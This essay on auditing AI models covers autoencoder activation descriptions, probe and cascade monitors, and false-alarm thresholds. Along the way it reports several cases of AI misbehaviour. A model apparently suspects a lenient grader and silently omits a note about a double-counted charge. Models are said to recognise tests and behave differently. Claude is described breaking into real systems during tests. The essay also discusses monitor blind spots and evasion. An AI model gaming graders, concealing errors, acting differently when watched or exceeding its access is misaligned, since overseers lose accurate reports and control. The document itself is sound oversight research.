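Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 5 (*System Card*, July 2026) used internal evidence from a natural language autoencoder. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced this tool. One language model describes an activation in a short text, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that text. Training rewards both models when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

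An investigator based on Claude read these descriptions for transcripts that Anthropic's behavioural monitors had flagged as concerning. In one, Opus 5 was checking expenses and noticed that two rules would count the same receipt twice. It planned in its visible reasoning to include both charges and note the overlap. The descriptions for the same tokens included "maybe the grader is lenient", although the prompt did not mention grading. The final answer gave the doubled total without the note.

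This is useful evidence about that transcript, partly because anyone can check that the note is missing. It is much weaker evidence that nothing similar happens elsewhere, because the investigator read only transcripts that already looked suspicious and the activations came from an earlier snapshot of the model.

Denamganaï (2026) proves in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that good reconstruction doesn't establish that the descriptions are true. Suppose the describing model always swapped the words "lenient" and "strict", and the rebuilding model swapped them back. The reconstructions would be just as good, but a human reader would draw the wrong conclusion.

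Denamganaï also tested whether a language model could use the descriptions to pick out a true account of a conversation from similar false ones. A score of 0% means the descriptions helped no more than shuffled ones, and 100% means perfect ranking. The language model scored 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B, compared with 92% to 100% when it read the conversation itself. Both models are much smaller than Opus 5, so the results don't give an error rate for Anthropic's tool. They suggest that auditors should treat a description as a lead until other evidence supports it.

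In November, Anthropic reported results from a similar investigation of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of its automated audit transcripts, internal evidence linked the model's awareness of being tested to a specific choice it made, compared with 32% for Opus 5. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, readers can't tell how far to discount good behaviour in those transcripts.

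### Why repeating a check may not help

Auditors often try to make up for an unreliable tool by checking more than once. This works well for independent errors and badly for systematic ones. Suppose a probe misses 1% of harmful cases in nine tenths of inputs and 91% in the remaining tenth. Its overall miss rate is

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.91 = 0.10

If a second probe had the same overall miss rate and its errors were independent of the first probe's, both would miss a case only 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of the time. Now suppose the two probes learned from similar data and share the weak region, with independent errors inside and outside it. Both miss a case with probability

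0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.91² ≈ 0.083

The second check therefore lowers the miss rate from 10% to about 8.3% instead of 1%. Ten such probes together would still miss about 3.9% of cases, nearly all in the weak region.

In general, the chance that two tools both miss a case is the product of their average miss rates plus the covariance of those rates across inputs. The covariance is positive when the tools are weak on the same inputs, as it is here (0.073), and negative when one tool is strong where the other is weak. If each probe had the same miss rates as before but their weak tenths didn't overlap, both would miss only 0.19% of cases, fewer than if their errors were independent. An auditor with a failure forecast for each tool can choose a pair like this. Without the forecasts, the auditor may treat two tools that agree on most inputs as strong confirmation of each other.

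### What to do with a flagged input

The simplest choice is to set flagged inputs aside. If a forecast perfectly identified the tenth of inputs where the probe is weak, the probe would cover the other 90% and miss 1% of cases among them. The auditor could then make a strong claim about the accepted inputs, but none about the flagged ones. This may be acceptable if the flagged inputs are mostly harmless boilerplate, but not if they include most of the attempts to evade the monitor.

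An audit can avoid this gap by measuring the flagged input exactly, if a good reference measurement exists, such as a patched run or a human label. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) recommends human review alongside a probe that detects false answers to financial questions. The probe ranks the answers for reviewers but doesn't certify them. It helped most with confident answers, where the model's output gives little warning of an error.

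The auditor can also pass the input to a stronger monitor, which is called a cascade. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to recognise conversations that could lead to significant harm, such as some requests for medical advice. The model had already computed the activations, so a probe used roughly a millionth as much computation as a language-model monitor. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language model caught 55%.

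In the cascade, conversations with probe scores closest to the median go to a language model, and the final score is the average of the probe's and the language model's scores. For a given amount of computation, this worked better than either monitor alone. It even worked with a one-billion-parameter language model that did worse than the probe when each was used alone. This suggests that the two monitors made different mistakes, as in the example with separate weak regions.

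Closeness to the median is a crude failure forecast because it never flags mistakes that the probe makes with high confidence. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (2026) adds that the rule can't handle inputs as they arrive, because it first needs a batch of scores. The rule also doesn't account for whether the stronger monitor, a language model, would correct the probe. Suppose the probe has a 40% risk of error on conversation A and 30% on conversation B, while the language model's risks are 40% and 2%. Sending B to the language model reduces the risk of error by 28 percentage points, while sending A doesn't reduce it, even though the probe is less reliable on A.

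Kramár and colleagues built a cascade for Gemini that made fewer errors than either of its parts. They describe another, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, that kept most of the language model's performance while using little more compute than the probe alone. They also mention a study by Youstra and colleagues in which probes defended better than language models against attacks written in cipher. A monitor that is stronger on average may therefore be weaker on the inputs that a forecast flags, so the auditor should measure its error on those inputs separately.

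### Certified alarm thresholds

A monitor also needs a threshold for raising an alarm. An auditor can limit false alarms without assuming that the scores follow any particular distribution. The method uses n negatives, which are inputs known not to contain the behaviour, and sets the threshold at their highest score. If a new negative comes from the same source, each of the n + 1 inputs is equally likely to have the highest score. The chance that the new one exceeds the threshold is therefore at most

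1 / (n + 1)

The auditor needs at least 99 comparable negatives to guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most 1% in this way. *Towards Computational Provenance* (2026) used 512 and obtained a limit of 1/513, or about 0.2%. It presents this limit as a guarantee only for the tested setting.

The limit is an average over all the sets of negatives that the auditor might have collected, and a particular set can be unlucky. If all 99 negatives happen to score below the level that only 1% of negatives exceed, the threshold will be too low. The chance of this is 0.99⁹⁹, or 37%. Gao uses a stricter standard, in which the false-alarm rate must stay below α with a confidence of 1 − δ. A threshold at the highest score then requires

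n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

| Limit on false alarms | Negatives needed on average | Negatives needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |

*ConformalGuard* (2026) found the same difference in practice. With 100 legitimate examples and a target false-alarm rate of 1%, the average rate stayed below the target, but the rate for an individual set of examples could exceed it. The paper recommends using at least 1,000 examples.

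On one set of web tasks, Gao had only 23 independent negatives, too few to certify even a 10% limit on false alarms, so the monitor raised no alarms. Gao reports this as an abstention because reporting a 0% false-alarm rate would have made it look like a success.

The negatives also have to match whatever triggers a response. If a probe raises a false alarm on 5% of steps and a task has ten independent steps, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The auditor can avoid this buildup of false alarms by calibrating on the highest score in each complete task. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) does so for probes that predict a robot's failures.

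Tied scores cause a smaller problem, mainly for language models that rate inputs with whole numbers. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), the threshold for the language model Kimi K3 was meant to flag 1% of benign transcripts but flagged only 23 of 3,846 (0.6%). Ties can cause this kind of shortfall. Breaking them at random recovers some detections but makes individual verdicts arbitrary. When *ConformalGuard* broke ties at random in scores from GPT-4o, detection rose from 56% to 80%, but 17% of the decisions depended on the random draw.

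The guarantee depends on the new inputs resembling the negatives, and it doesn't limit misses. An auditor could use the same reasoning to limit misses by setting the threshold at the lowest score among n real cases of the behaviour. A 1% limit would then need 99 comparable cases, but there are no cases to use if nobody has observed the behaviour.

### How much reassurance a clean result gives

Some people would see predictable errors as good news, because auditors can send inputs that one method handles badly to another. In the probe example, suppose a second monitor misses only 5% of cases in the weak tenth. Sending that tenth to it lowers the overall miss rate from 10% to 1.4%. If the probe missed 10% of cases everywhere, sending any tenth of inputs to the same monitor would lower the rate only to 9.5%. David and colleagues make a similar argument about typos, whose effect on a last-token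 probe could be repaired because it was so local.

Patterned errors can also make a clean result less reassuring, because a hidden behaviour is likely to appear in inputs that resemble each other. Suppose it appears in five transcripts. If the probe's errors were independent, it would miss all five one time in 100,000. If all five fall in the probe's weak region, it would miss them all 62% of the time. An auditor who doesn't know about the weak region could therefore greatly underestimate the risk of missing the behaviour, even with an accurate average miss rate.

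Searches of transcripts can fail in the same way. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes scanning about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during tests. The scan found three incidents. The AI agent that gathered the transcripts had missed an entire set containing a fourth, so scanning the original transcripts again would not have found it.

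Behavioural tests have a related weakness when models can recognise them. The UK AI Security Institute tested Opus 5 before release and found almost no willingness to continue sabotaging safety research. It warned that, when asked, the model could tell the tests from real use, so good results might not represent its behaviour in deployment. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, more tests of the same kind will produce the same misleading result.

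A more basic objection is that checking a forecast on ordinary inputs gives little evidence about how it performs on the rare inputs that an audit exists to find. Suppose one transcript in 10,000 contains the behaviour, and the auditor labels 3,000 at random to check the probe and its failure forecast. The sample has a 74% chance of containing no transcript with the behaviour. The probe could then miss every real case, and the forecast could rate all those misses as safe, without either error showing up in the sample.

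Planted cases help only as far as they resemble real ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that benchmarks built around a single training method can create false confidence in tools that fail on harder targets. Denamganaï makes a similar point about descriptions of activations. Claims that a reader can check against the conversation are the easy case, so if a tool fails on them, there is no reason to expect it to succeed on claims about hidden processing.

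This objection is convincing against a forecast that a tool will succeed, but weaker against a forecast that it will fail, because an analyst can sometimes work out that a known weakness extends to rare inputs, as with probes that average their scores over very long prompts. An auditor therefore needs less evidence to discount a clean result where a forecast predicts failure than to trust one where it predicts success.

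### What an audit report should disclose

A reader can judge a clean result only if the report includes four things:

- **Coverage.** The report should give this figure both overall and for each important type of input. Coverage of 90% could mean 100% of ordinary requests and almost none of the coded ones. The report should also explain how the auditors chose the inputs in the first place, since the investigation of Opus 5 started from transcripts that other monitors had flagged.
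- **Error on accepted inputs.** Misses and false alarms need separate figures. If one transcript in 1,000 is harmful, a probe that never raises an alarm is right 99.9% of the time. The number of cases matters too. If a probe catches all of 299 independent cases, the auditors can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of similar ones. If it catches all of 30, they can only put the limit at about 10%.
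- **The data behind both figures.** Readers need to know where the inputs and labels came from, whether the test used sources that played no part in training, and which version of the model produced the activations. They also need to know whether the harmful cases were real or planted.
- **What happened to the rest.** The report should give the number of inputs that the auditors set aside, measured exactly or passed to another monitor. For that monitor, it should give the error rate on the inputs it received, not on a general benchmark.

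Anthropic's later search for cybersecurity incidents shows how much such figures can help. Its first stage scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million, or 1.9%, to Claude for review. The search re-found the four known incidents and found no others of similar or worse severity. Finding all four is encouraging, but it would be consistent with a detection rate as low as 47% even if the cases were independent. All four came from evaluations built by the same partner, so they are weaker evidence about other kinds of incidents.

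Suppose an audit ran a probe on 50,000 transcripts from the released model, and the forecast accepted 45,000 of them and flagged the other 5,000. On accepted inputs from three new sources, the probe missed 2 of 300 planted cases. Reviewers read a random 1,000 of the flagged transcripts and found 4 harmful ones. A reader can work out from these figures that the 4,000 unread transcripts probably contain about 16 more.
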